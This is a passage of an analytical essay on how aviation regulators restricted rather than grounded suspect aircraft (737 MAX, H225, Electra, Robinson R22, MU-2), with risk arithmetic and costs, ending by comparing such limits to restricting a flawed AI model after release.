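Operators can also miss an inspection that a directive requires. In March 2008 the FAA proposed to fine Southwest Airlines $10.2 million for flying 46 Boeing 737s on nearly 60,000 flights without required checks for fuselage cracks. Mechanics found cracks in six of the aircraft when they did the checks. The FAA then audited every large US airline's compliance with its directives.

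The audit soon extended to the MD-80, a twin-engine McDonnell Douglas airliner. A 2006 directive required airlines to inspect and secure the wiring in its wheel well, because chafed wires could short-circuit and start a fire. FAA inspectors found that some aircraft deviated from the instructions in details such as the spacing of the ties around the wires. Between the end of March and mid-April, airlines cancelled about 3,450 flights, most of them at American Airlines, which had the largest MD-80 fleet.

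The FAA set up a team to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Airworthiness Directives Process Review Technical Report* (2009) attributes the cancellations to conflicting readings of the work instructions, unclear guidance from the manufacturer, poor workmanship and only a few cases of real noncompliance. The team concluded that the system of directives had worked well throughout the history of air transport and needed no fundamental change. Most members were independent consultants or came from airlines, their trade association or Boeing, so the team was likely to sympathise with the airlines. But it also had the FAA's own audit, which reviewed 5,628 directives and found 98% compliance.

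The team mainly criticised inspectors for treating any deviation from a directive as proof that the aircraft was unfit to fly, while accepting minor departures from the rest of the approved design. It recommended that inspectors use professional judgement, helped by a decision chart, and that manufacturers explain the safety purpose of each instruction and mark the critical steps. A mechanic who knows that the aim is to stop wires from rubbing can tell whether a slightly misplaced tie matters.

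The argument against more discretion is that professionals can agree and still be wrong. Engineers at Boeing judged the MD-11's split bearing race harmless for more than 14 years, and the airlines and the FAA did not challenge them. The team's proposal carries less risk because it concerned how strictly to apply an existing order, whereas the MD-11 engineers had no order and were deciding whether the fault was dangerous at all.

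Part 39 already let the FAA approve an alternative method of compliance when a deviation was harmless. The team found that the FAA had stopped approving such methods at one point during the dispute because of "perceived political concerns". Until approvals resumed, an airline whose wiring was safe but not exactly as ordered had to rework the aircraft before flying it.

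## When a restriction was not enough: the Boeing 737 MAX and the H225 helicopter

The FAA's limits on the Electra and the 787 changed how the aircraft flew, but after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the agency changed only what pilots should do when a fault appeared. Airlines kept flying the plane while Boeing rewrote the software responsible, and a second 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first. In 2016, regulators with largely the same evidence disagreed about whether the Airbus H225, a helicopter that carried workers to North Sea oil platforms, was safe to fly.

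### The fault behind the Lion Air crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Airlines had been flying the type for about 17 months.

The software central to the crash was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it to make the MAX feel like earlier 737s, so that pilots could switch to it with little training. If the wing met the air at too steep an angle while the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, called the angle of attack.

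According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the Lion Air aircraft had a refurbished sensor that was off by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. They did not know the system existed, because in 2016 Boeing had asked to leave it out of the crew manual and the FAA had agreed. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor the day before and landed safely.

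### New instructions for pilots

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings. The FAA issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), AD 2018-23-51, the next day. The agency wrote that, according to Boeing's analysis, a falsely high reading from one sensor could cause "repeated nose-down trim commands of the horizontal stabilizer", and that the aircraft might lose altitude and hit the ground.

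The FAA (2018) gave operators three days from receiving its directive to revise the flight manual's limitations and operating procedures. If the stabiliser moved without a command and the crew noticed any of nine other signs, they had to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The signs included a stall warning on one side only, disagreement between the two pilots' airspeed or altitude readings, rising control forces and an autopilot that disconnected. The crew had to flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor and stop the movement permanently. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

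The FAA's order set no limit on speed, altitude, weather or route, and required no inspection, training or software change. It did not mention MCAS by name, the crash that prompted the order, or how the software used the sensor. The New York Times reported that an FAA manager had engineers remove a reference to MCAS from an earlier draft at the last minute, and the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, later confirmed to Congress that the FAA had removed it. He explained that the name appeared nowhere in the pilots' documents and might confuse a crew in an emergency, who needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser rather than investigate its cause.

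Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information, and newspapers reported on it within two days. The FAA did not add MCAS to the mandatory page. When the FAA (2018) published the directive in the Federal Register on 6 December, the last sentence of a table was missing, and the document had to be republished in full.

### The December calculation

FAA engineers estimated the danger on 3 December 2018, using the agency's standard method for airliners, and presented the result to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. The committee later published their main inputs and results:

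- One crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated wrongly.
- A crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.
- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years.
- Without a correction to MCAS, even with the November directive in force, the fleet would suffer more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years.
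- Boeing would have a correction ready by July 2019.

Good Morning America gives the life of the fleet as about 45 years instead of 30.

The officials had to decide whether a fleet much smaller than 4,800 aircraft could fly for seven months with the old software. Nobody proposed flying 4,800 aircraft that way for decades, though critics have often quoted the 15 crashes as if the FAA had accepted them. The committee's figures allow a rough estimate of the seven-month risk. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had about 240 MAXs at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by March 2019. If deliveries had continued at that pace, the fleet would have flown about 233 aircraft-years between the board meeting and mid-July.

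The FAA's inputs then give a 2.4% chance of another crash before the correction, or about five expected deaths, somewhat more than the three that the FAA's guideline allows during a correction. The FAA's current draft handbook also has a one-death guideline for preventing a second crash, which the fleet would have passed by early February. If the fleet's life was 45 years, the expected deaths fall to about three. On these inputs, letting the type fly until July was at the edge of what the method permits.

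The estimate depends directly on the share of crews who fail, as the same arithmetic with other shares shows:

| Crews who fail to respond properly | Chance of another crash before mid-July 2019 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, the FAA's assumption | 2.4% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 47 |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 235 |

The engineers could have checked their inputs against the type's first 17 months. If a false reading caused a crash only when the crew failed to respond correctly, and one crew in 100 failed, as the FAA assumed, then 15 crashes over the life of the fleet imply about 1,500 false readings. At that rate, the MAXs in service would have had about two false readings by the time of the Lion Air crash, which matches the two that crews had met. One of those two crews had lost the aircraft, but on the FAA's assumption the expected number of crashes by then was only 0.018, which means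 the chance of any crash was less than 2%.

### Why officials let the type fly

Officials could answer that the Lion Air pilots had faced the fault without warning, and that crews flying after 7 November had the directive. Pilots already trained for a runaway stabiliser, and the two switches stopped the stabiliser moving whatever the cause. Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November and argued that MCAS did not depend on one sensor alone, because the trained pilot was the backup. The Boeing officials expected to finish the new software in about six weeks.

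Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to congressional staff a year later. Asked whether he had relied on pilots to prevent a catastrophe before the software was fixed, he replied, "Pilots are part of the system." He also called the directive an interim measure, since the real fix was the redesign that Boeing had begun right after the crash.

Regulators rely on pilots in this way for many faults, and aircraft could hardly fly otherwise. An engine failure at take-off, for example, is also dangerous, and the usual protection is a crew that has practised handling it. The December calculation also seemed to confirm that the remaining risk was tolerable for a few months.

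Dickson offered another defence at a hearing in December 2019, testifying that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash. He later undermined this defence in written answers, explaining that the FAA knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had already decided to require a redesign by the time it issued the directive.

### What the procedure asked of a crew

The weakness of the November directive on the MAX was that it relied on pilots to counter the fault. An Electra's propeller wobble, by contrast, died out at 225 knots whether or not the crew knew about it. The MAX directive left the sensor just as likely to fail and MCAS just as likely to respond, so a crew had to recognise the problem and stop it within seconds. The directive's whole benefit therefore depended on the crew's response, the one input that the FAA had not tested.

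In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, whereas FAA guidance assumes four seconds for a runaway stabiliser. He judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. One slow response does not establish how often crews fail, but it was a reason to test ordinary airline crews on the failure before trusting a figure of one in 100.

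The test pilot may even have had an easier task than an airline crew. According to the NTSB, Boeing had not allowed for the simultaneous alarms that a bad sensor sets off. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the shock of such a crisis makes it harder for a pilot to analyse it.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, told Congress that the directive's list of signs was long, did not point clearly to MCAS, and described something that looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time and stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, but could start again five seconds later. One of the signs, a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAXs because of a software error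 that Boeing had known about since 2017.

The FAA also had incomplete knowledge of the software when it made the estimate. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January 2019, a month after the estimate. Bahrami told congressional staff that he did not know the details of the calculation.

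The arrangement did not keep the risk from growing while Boeing worked on the correction, which took much longer than six weeks. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, raising the number in service by about 60%. Boeing and the FAA were also still discussing what pilots needed to learn about the new version of MCAS. On 30 January Boeing proposed the lowest level of training, which meant only reading about the system. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal, with simulator tests planned for 13 March.

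On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty angle-of-attack reading had again set off MCAS. The flight recorders showed that the crew had used the cutout switches, as the directive required. By then the aircraft was flying very fast, and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have turned the electric trim back on to get the nose up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Investigators have disagreed about how well the crew managed their speed, but the crash showed that a crew could know the procedure, start it and still lose the aircraft.

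### Three days in March

After the crash, regulators faced the same question again, and most of them grounded the type before the FAA did. Times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of Washington.

| When | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the 737 MAX. The FAA notifies other countries that it has no data on which to act |
| By 12 March | Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore have also grounded it |
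| 12 March, 19:00 | EASA's suspension takes effect |
| 12 March, 22:10 | The FAA announces that it sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 March | Canada grounds the type |
| 13 March, 19:00 | The FAA grounds the type |

On 12 March, the FAA and EASA knew roughly the same facts but required different levels of evidence. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) described the earlier crash and the FAA's directive, and suspended flights because nobody could yet exclude a common cause. The FAA wanted evidence of a link between the crashes before it would act, and the wreckage and flight recorders had not yet provided any. The FAA pointed out that evening that Britain, China and Australia did not have better data, but those countries did not think they needed it.

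Boeing called the next morning with the evidence. Satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and investigators in Ethiopia had found a part indicating that the flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can act. Bahrami walked to the office of the acting administrator, Dan Elwell, and told him that they needed to ground the fleet.

Before the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, individual engineers in its Seattle office had recommended doing so because the two accidents looked alike, according to an inspector general's finding reported by NBC San Diego. One engineer drafted an estimate that the risk was 13 times the FAA's standard, with a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. The estimate never went through management review because officials considered the flight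 data too limited. The inputs from December would have given the same fleet about a 0.7% chance of an accident over 60 days, so the new estimate was nearly 40 times higher.

Waiting for data until 13 March probably mattered less than the decision in November to let the type keep flying under a directive, which it did for four months. At the engineer's rate, the whole fleet had about a 1.4% chance of a third crash in three days of flying. Most of the world had stopped flying the type by the end of those three days, and the 74 aircraft of US airlines alone had only about a 0.3% chance.

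In 2023, the inspector general asked the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and to revise its risk handbook, HSToday reported. He also found that the agency "lacks quantifiable human factors data, such as pilot reactions to non-normal situations", according to AVweb. The FAA had needed such data for the MAX more than four years earlier.

The US grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars. In November 2020 the FAA replaced the 2018 directive with one that required new flight-control software, which compares readings from both sensors and does not push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing also stopped opposing simulator training for MAX pilots.

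### The EC225 and the 2012 ditchings

The Super Puma is a family of large helicopters that carried many crews to and from North Sea oil platforms. Later models include the EC225, which Airbus Helicopters now calls the H225, and the closely related AS332 L2. A helicopter's main gearbox links the engines to the rotor, and if it breaks apart in flight, the crew cannot save the aircraft.

In 2012 two EC225s came down on the sea, one off Aberdeen in May and one off Shetland in October. All 33 people on board survived. In each helicopter a shaft in the main gearbox had cracked through, which stopped the pumps that oiled the gearbox. The crews switched on an emergency lubrication system, but ditched after a false warning indicated that it had failed too.

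Britain and Norway then barred the type from flying over seas where people might not survive a ditching. This was not a full grounding, but it ended most of the type's work in the North Sea. The manufacturer traced the cracks to the design and corrosion of the shaft. In July 2013 the regulators let flights resume on condition that operators inspected the shaft and monitored gearbox vibration for signs of a crack until a redesigned shaft was available. These checks suited the fault because engineers knew where the crack started, and a crack changed the vibration before the shaft failed.

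### The crash at Turøy

On 29 April 2016 an H225 returning to Bergen from the Gullfaks B platform lost its main rotor after a gear failed, and crashed near the Norwegian island of Turøy. All 13 people on board died. It was the worst helicopter accident on the Norwegian shelf since 1997, according to OE Digital's *UK, Norway clear Super Pumas, subject to checks*. In 2009 a similar gear failure on an AS332 L2 off Scotland had killed 16 people.

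Norway grounded the H225 but exempted search and rescue flights, according to Offshore Energy's *Ban on Super Puma helicopters lifted* (2016). By June, Norway had extended the ban to the AS332 L2 and to rescue flights. Britain restricted commercial flights in both types.

EASA, which oversees the H225's design, began with inspections. On 3 May it ordered checks of the main rotor drive, and on 1 June checks of the bars that attach the gearbox to the fuselage. A day later it prohibited flight altogether (Civil Aviation Authority, 2017). By then Norway's accident investigators had found signs of fatigue in a gear inside the gearbox, which mechanics could not examine by looking at the bars. For a month, helicopters outside Norway and Britain could fly under inspections that would not have found the fault.

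The broken part was a second-stage planet gear, one of eight that circle a central gear and slow the engines' rotation to rotor speed. Magnetic detectors in the gearbox collect metal particles from the oil so that mechanics can find a wearing part. But the crack in this gear had grown beneath the surface and shed little metal, and the crew had no warning.

### Why EASA and the northern regulators disagreed

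EASA lifted its ban on 7 October 2016. EASA (2016) required operators to remove the type of planet gear that had failed and use another type with a reliable service record. They also had to replace those gears at less than half the previous time limit and check more thoroughly for metal particles. The agency argued that the remaining gear type was under less stress and that these measures could restore "an acceptable level of safety" (quoted in AINonline's *EASA Clears Super Pumas for Service Return*, 2016). It called the directive an interim action.

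Britain and Norway kept their bans. The Norwegian CAA (2016) wrote that it had made the decision together with Britain and was waiting for the results of the accident investigation. FlightGlobal's *EASA lifts flight ban on Super Puma helicopters* (2016) reported that the British authority gave the same reason.

No authority knew in October why the gear had started to crack. EASA thought it could manage without knowing the cause if it removed the gear most likely to fail, shortened the service life of the other and improved detection. But the second gear's reliable record proved little, because the unknown cause might lie outside the gear and affect both types. The shorter life and closer checks partly answered this objection, though the Turøy crack had shown that detection could miss such damage.

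The regulators were also making different decisions. EASA was deciding whether the design was fit to fly anywhere, while Britain and Norway were deciding whether to let operators carry oil workers across the North Sea, on flights their jobs required, soon after an accident that had killed 13 people. According to the CAA's *Minutes of the 506th Board Meeting* (2017), the return had two stages. Regulators would first decide whether the helicopters were safe enough, and the industry would then assess whether crews and passengers were willing to fly in them.

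Britain's conditions went beyond EASA's. The CAA's *Minutes of the 505th Board Meeting* (2017) record that in February the board agreed to a phased return only if operators complied with the EASA directives and met further requirements, including stricter equipment checks, more frequent monitoring and approval of a safety case. The board also wanted a permanent ban on planet gears made by FAG, a German bearing company, and on any gear that had suffered heavy shock. In March the British and Norwegian authorities jointly extended their restrictions.

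EASA tightened its own rules while the two countries waited. Its October directive had covered particle detectors and oil filters. In March 2017 it added inspections of the oil cooler, where metal particles could also collect, and in June it added a modification. Airbus offered an additional magnetic plug between the gearbox and the cooler. Operators who had resumed flying in October therefore flew for months with weaker detection than the regulators later wanted. No second gear failure followed, but few H225s were flying, so this is weak evidence about which regulator was right.

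On 7 July 2017, the CAA (2017) and its Norwegian counterpart announced plans to lift their restrictions, nine months after EASA had lifted its own. John McColl, the CAA's head of airworthiness, said it was "not a decision we have taken lightly", according to the BBC's *Super Puma 225s can take to the skies again* (2017), and the trade union Unite expressed concern. The CAA said it had relied on evidence from EASA and Airbus, mainly about how long the gears could safely run and how well the particle detectors worked. Some of that evidence, including the safety case for the North Sea, was confidential, so oil workers could not examine it.

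The CAA also acted before there was a final explanation, relying on what it called the "best known root cause". Norway's investigators did not publish their final report until July 2018. However, the British and Norwegian regulators required more evidence than EASA had accepted in October.

In the MAX and H225 cases, the authority responsible for the design was more willing to let the type fly than some of the countries whose people flew in it. India had likewise been stricter than EASA about the A320neo. One reason may be that the design authority has the most data and the closest contact with the manufacturer, and so sees less need for precaution. It may also be reluctant to conclude that a design it approved is unsafe. Other countries' regulators have less information and usually bear none of a foreign manufacturer's losses, which makes it easier for them to impose a ban. There are too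 few cases to tell how much each reason matters. Because each country can set its own limits, one authority's mistake at least can't keep a type flying everywhere.

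## How well restrictions have worked, and what they cost

The table compares eight restrictions from the earlier sections whose outcomes are reasonably clear. It leaves out the DC-10's cargo door because the FAA issued no binding order until after the second accident.

| Type and year | Limit | Cause known at the time? | Time in force | Further accidents from the same fault | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
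| Lockheed Electra, 1960 | Cruise at 225 knots or less | No | 9 months, longer for unmodified aircraft | None | Stronger engine mounts and wings |
| Boeing 767 with PW4000 engines, 1991 | Thrust reversers off | Partly | Under 5 months | None | Extra valve, later a third lock |
| ATR 42 and 72, 1994 | No flight in icing | Partly | 1 month | None | Crew procedures, then larger boots |
| ATR 42 and 72, 1996 | Leave icing when a side window ices over | Yes | Open-ended | No fatal repeat of the aileron fault, but fatal icing stalls in 2002 and 2024 | Has not ended |
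| H225 helicopter, 2016 (EASA) | One gear type banned, shorter life for the other | No | At least 9 months | None | Unclear |
| Boeing 787 with Trent 1000 engines, 2018 | 140 minutes from an airport, with weight caps | Yes | At least 9 months | None | New blades, but the end date is unclear |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Crew procedure for a false sensor reading | Yes | 4 months | One crash, 157 deaths | Grounding, then new software |
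| Boeing 777 with PW4000 engines, 2019 | Blade imaging every 6,500 flights | Yes | About 2 years | Two blade failures, no deaths | Inspection before the next flight, then every 1,000 flights |

### Why the table gives no success rate

In six of the eight cases, the fault caused no further accident while the limit applied. Most of these aircraft would probably have avoided another accident for a few months anyway, so this does not mean that restrictions work three times out of four.

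If a restriction just meets the FAA's guideline of three expected deaths, a 200-seat type has about a 2% chance of crashing before the repair. Eight such restrictions would all end without a crash about 85% of the time. If the real risk were five times higher, they would still do so 43% of the time. The actual result, one fatal crash in eight, has a 14% chance at the lower risk and a 38% chance at the higher one, which is weak evidence that the estimates are too optimistic.

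The sample is also skewed. The FAA has issued thousands of directives, and these eight are well documented mostly because an aircraft had crashed or an engine had failed. The MAX directive is famous only because a second crash followed it, so the table probably overrepresents restrictions that failed. But it also leaves out the hardest cases, because regulators restrict the types they judge safe enough to fly and ground the ones that worry them most, such as the MD-11.

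Finally, there was no comparison fleet of Electras flying at full speed, so it is unknown how many crashes, if any, the speed restriction prevented. The best substitute is a type that crashed often enough to have a measurable accident rate before and after the FAA intervened. Airliners rarely do, but the Robinson R22 helicopter and the Mitsubishi MU-2, a twin-turboprop business aeroplane, did. For both, the FAA's main response was mandatory pilot training, so their records mainly show how well a regulator can reduce risk through the crew.

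### The Robinson R22 and R44

The R22 is a two-seat helicopter that many schools use to train beginners, and the R44 is its four-seat relative. Their two-blade rotor tilts like a seesaw on top of a mast. If it tilts too far, the hub strikes the mast (mast bumping), and a blade can then cut into the cabin or tail. Flying at low G, when the helicopter is nearly weightless, can cause this, as can a slow rotor or a large, abrupt control movement.

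The NTSB's *Robinson Helicopter Company R22 Loss of Main Rotor Control Accidents* (1996) began with a June 1992 crash that fit none of the usual explanations. An R22 broke up over San Pablo Bay, California, during a lesson. The student's tape recording of the lesson showed that the rotor was turning at normal speed until the breakup, and the instructor had 2,000 hours in the R22.

To find out whether the R22 was unusual, the investigators reviewed 500 fatal US helicopter accidents from 1981 to 1994. They selected those in which the pilot lost control with no sign of mechanical failure, bad visibility, drugs or alcohol. They then divided the number for each model by its flight hours, which the FAA estimates from surveys.

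| Model | Fatal loss-of-control accidents | Flight hours | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson R22 | 23 | 1.5 million | 1.51 |
| Nine other models combined | 20 | 24.1 million | 0.08 |

The R22's rate was about 18 times that of the other nine models combined. The most similar model in size and use was the Bell 47, another light helicopter popular with flight schools. After the investigators allowed for errors in the estimated hours, the R22's lowest plausible rate was still above the Bell's highest.

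According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB recommended grounding both Robinson types in 1994, but the FAA refused. In January 1995 the FAA instead barred them from flying in surface winds above 25 knots, in gusting winds above 15 knots, and in moderate or worse turbulence. The training rule, SFAR 73, followed in February and required special ground instruction, more hours with an instructor, and regular flight reviews in the same model. In May the FAA also banned pilots from deliberately putting the helicopters into low G.

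The NTSB reported in April 1996 that no US Robinson had lost control of its main rotor since the changes, and took this as a sign that they were working. But its own list of accidents includes no US accident of this kind between November 1987 and November 1990, when none of these restrictions existed, so a little over a year without one is weak evidence that the changes worked.

The FAA's case was not much stronger when it proposed to extend the training rule. Its *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (1997) counted 16 fatal accidents from rotor contact, with 26 deaths, in the ten years to 1994, and none in the almost three years since. The agency attributed the change to the rule but acknowledged that it did not yet have enough data to show this statistically.

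Later evidence is better. The FAA's *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2002) recorded two such accidents, with one death, in about seven and a half years after the rule. The NTSB's list has 21 US accidents in the 14 years before the rule. If the yearly rate had not changed, the chance of so few falling in the later period would be about 0.4%.

The FAA's *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2009) examined nearly 100 R22 accidents from 2005 to 2008 and found none involving mast bumping, low rotor speed or low G. R22s flew about 331,000 hours in 2007, roughly three times their yearly average before the training rule. At the earlier rate of such accidents, four or five R22s would have lost their main rotor that year.

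The accidents became much rarer, but it is less clear which change was responsible. The wind limits can explain only part of the decline. Of the 31 R22 accidents worldwide that the NTSB examined, eight happened in winds or gusts known to exceed 15 knots, and the wind was unknown in two more. Even if every pilot had obeyed the limit, it would have prevented at most a third of them.

The training rule required instructors to practise low-G flight and recovery with their students, but the directive issued a few months later forbade it. The FAA's *Robinson Helicopter R-22 and R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2023) states that schools obeyed the ban. Any benefit from low-G instruction must therefore have come from the classroom. The contradiction lasted until the FAA's *Robinson Helicopter R-22 and R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2024) removed the training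 requirement.

Robinson was also adding stronger engines, hydraulic controls, new placards and a governor that holds the rotor speed steady to its helicopters. The governor addresses one known cause, a rotor that turns too slowly. In 2009 the FAA called the training a major factor in the improvement but acknowledged that the record might not be "solely attributed" to it.

A comparison with New Zealand suggests that the rule did not eliminate the danger in the United States. Data that Robinson supplied in 2016 show the same number of low-G mast-bumping accidents in both countries since 2000, so some US pilots still had them after the rule. About 300 Robinsons were flying in New Zealand and 2,700 in the United States, and New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, reported that the rate there was about nine times the US rate. TAIC explains that New Zealand's mountains and strong winds expose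 pilots to more turbulence, and that differences in use or hours flown may account for some of the gap. The ninefold figure is rough because it is based on the number of helicopters rather than hours flown.

Investigators of Robinson mast-bumping accidents have usually had to infer what happened from wreckage. According to the helicopter magazine Vertical, the first such accident with both cockpit video and flight data was a 2023 crash in Australia. The lack of recordings from earlier accidents makes it hard to determine exactly why those pilots lost control, and therefore which restriction would have saved them.

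The restrictions did not make the Robinson R22 and R44 unusually safe overall. In 2007 the two models together had 10.5 accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours, compared with 11.7 for two comparable training helicopters and 7.4 for three models with similar rotors.

The FAA could have acted much earlier. In its first review of the R22, in October 1982, it called the training rules for small helicopters "insufficient and unsafe" and promised a team to recommend changes. The NTSB found no sign that the FAA ever formed the team. Between that review and the 1995 rule, 17 more US R22s lost their main rotor, killing 28 people.

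### The Mitsubishi MU-2

Any pilot qualified to fly multi-engine aircraft could once fly an MU-2, even without turbine experience. The MU-2 has unusual control surfaces and handles differently from competing aircraft. In September 2005 the FAA told owners that MU-2s had been in 11 accidents in 18 months. A congressman asked for the whole fleet to be grounded, according to *Saving the MU-2* in the US pilots' magazine Flying.

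The FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Safety Evaluation Report* (2005) found, like two earlier reviews, that the design met the rules under which the agency had approved it. Three reviews of the R22 had reached the same conclusion. Having found no fault in the certification, the FAA focused on the pilots. Its *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008) required specific training and experience for anyone flying the MU-2B, and gave owners a year to comply.

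Accidents fell sharply, but published counts differ. The main counts come from the FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Training Requirements Update* (2016), *Flying*, and the trade publication AIN (2016).

| Source | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | 80 accidents and 40 "fatalities" in 20 years | 2 fatal accidents |
| Flying | 119 accidents and 257 deaths in 20 years | 8 accidents, 2 of them fatal |
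| AIN | 20 accidents, 16 of them fatal, and 35 deaths in 8 years | 8 accidents, 3 of them fatal, and 12 deaths in 8 years |

AIN's count is the most useful because it compares two periods of equal length for US-registered aircraft. Flying took its earlier figures from what it called a dismal 20 years, which makes the improvement look larger. The FAA's figure of 40 "fatalities" may be a count of fatal accidents, since AIN found 35 deaths in the last eight years alone. AIN's three fatal accidents include a March 2016 crash that killed seven people, which may have happened after the other counts were made.

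If the rule had made no difference and MU-2s had flown equally in both periods, the chance that three or fewer of the 19 fatal accidents would fall in the second period would be about 0.2%. If flying had fallen by a quarter, the chance would be about 1.3%, and if it had halved, about 8%. There is no reliable figure for how much MU-2s flew. The FAA had no estimate of the fleet's hours in 2005, and AIN (2010) warned that all such figures come from surveys and estimates.

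Some improvement was also likely without any rule. Eleven accidents in 18 months is about seven a year, nearly twice the four a year implied by the FAA's 20-year count. The agency acted during a bad spell, and such spells usually end on their own. The eight-year comparison covers more than the worst months, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The fall in MU-2 crashes also began before the rule took effect, so the rule itself cannot explain it. According to AIN (2008), no MU-2 had crashed since the three fatal accidents of 2006, and training companies began teaching the proposed requirements before they became law. That early training might explain the fall. If it does, AIN's comparison understates the benefit, because it counts some trained pilots in the "before" period.

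It is uncertain how the MU-2 then ranked against other types. Flying (2011) claimed that the MU-2's accident rate had become the lowest among comparable turboprops. Almost two years earlier, AIN had listed several turboprops with lower fatal accident rates, including the whole King Air family. The two comparisons may cover different years, and both depend on estimated flight hours.

### Who pays for a restriction

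The Robinson training rule costs little, and pilots pay for it. In 1997 the FAA estimated that a new instructor who wanted to teach in both models would need 75 extra flight hours, costing $15,000. In 2009 it estimated that the rule would cost $9.8 million in total over ten years and prevent 22 deaths. It valued that benefit at $129 million. The estimate assumes that the rule caused the entire drop in the accident rate, which is doubtful. Even so, the rule would cover its cost if it prevented only one in thirteen of those deaths.

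Neither training rule seems to have deterred buyers. In 2002 the FAA noted that almost seven years of extra training costs had apparently not affected Robinson's sales. AIN (2009) reported that the MU-2 was becoming more popular after its rule and that prices were holding up better than those of similar older aircraft. Owners may have welcomed a rule made in response to demands for a grounding. In New Zealand, by contrast, the number of registered Robinsons fell from 335 in early 2014 to 205 in 2023, according to TAIC (2024), which gives no reason for the fall.

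A grounding costs far more than a restriction, and the manufacturer usually bears much of the expense. In January 2020, while the 737 MAX was still grounded, Boeing estimated its total cost at about $18.6 billion. About $8.3 billion of that was compensation for airlines, and the rest was the cost of slowing and stopping production. Southwest, the largest US operator of the type, estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 operating profit by $828 million, and Boeing agreed to cover part of the loss.

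Rolls-Royce paid most of the cost of the Trent 1000 engine's problems. In late 2019 it expected them to cost it about £2.4 billion, or roughly $3 billion, between 2017 and 2023. The estimate covers several faults and includes repairs, replacement parts and compensation to airlines whose 787s were parked. It does not show what the FAA's range limit cost the airlines.

FedEx's experience gives a rough estimate of what the limit saved. FedEx expected the MD-11 grounding to cost up to $175 million and had 29 aircraft parked for about six months, or about $1 million per aircraft per month. At that rate, grounding 190 Boeing 787s for the 233 days before Rolls-Royce issued instructions for fitting new blades would have cost about $1.5 billion. The true figure would probably have been higher, since a new long-haul airliner earns more than an old freighter and fitting the blades took more time after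 the instructions were issued.

By the same measure, letting the 737 MAX fly from November 2018 to March 2019 saved airlines about $1.3 billion. The second crash killed 157 people, and the grounding that followed cost Boeing many times that amount. Boeing would have faced some of that cost anyway, because a grounding in November would also have lasted until it had working software. But it would have had to compensate airlines for fewer grounded aircraft, and it could have slowed production four months sooner.

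## How far the precedent carries to a suspect AI system

An AI developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model faces much the same choice as an aviation regulator with a suspect airliner. It can withdraw the model, or keep it running and block the uses in which the flaw is dangerous. The case for blocking is that most uses of a general-purpose model have nothing to do with the flaw. A model that can help an attacker break into a network also drafts letters and corrects spreadsheets, and that work could continue while engineers look for a fix. A restriction also disrupts less than a halt, so a developer may be willing to impose one earlier and on weaker evidence.

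Aviation offers some support for this. The FAA's range limit kept Boeing 787s in service for months without another accident from the same fault. But after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA also chose a measure short of grounding, and a second aircraft crashed.

### Proposals to restrict a model without shutting it down

The closest published version of the argument is *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). Its approach comes from cybersecurity, where companies plan in advance how to respond to a break-in. The paper recommends that AI developers prepare ways to restrict or withdraw a model after release, because earlier tests will miss some dangers and users will find new ways to make the model more capable. The measures it lists range from mild limits to complete removal, and most have a rough counterpart in aviation.

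| What the developer limits | Example | Closest aircraft limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Access only for approved customers | Norway's 2016 grounding of the H225, which at first exempted rescue flights |
| How much they use it | A cap on prompts per hour | Fewer flying hours |
| What it can do | Filtering out dangerous answers | Thrust reversers off on the Boeing 767 |
| What it is used for | No high-stakes uses, or no connection to other software | No long ocean crossings for some Boeing 787s |
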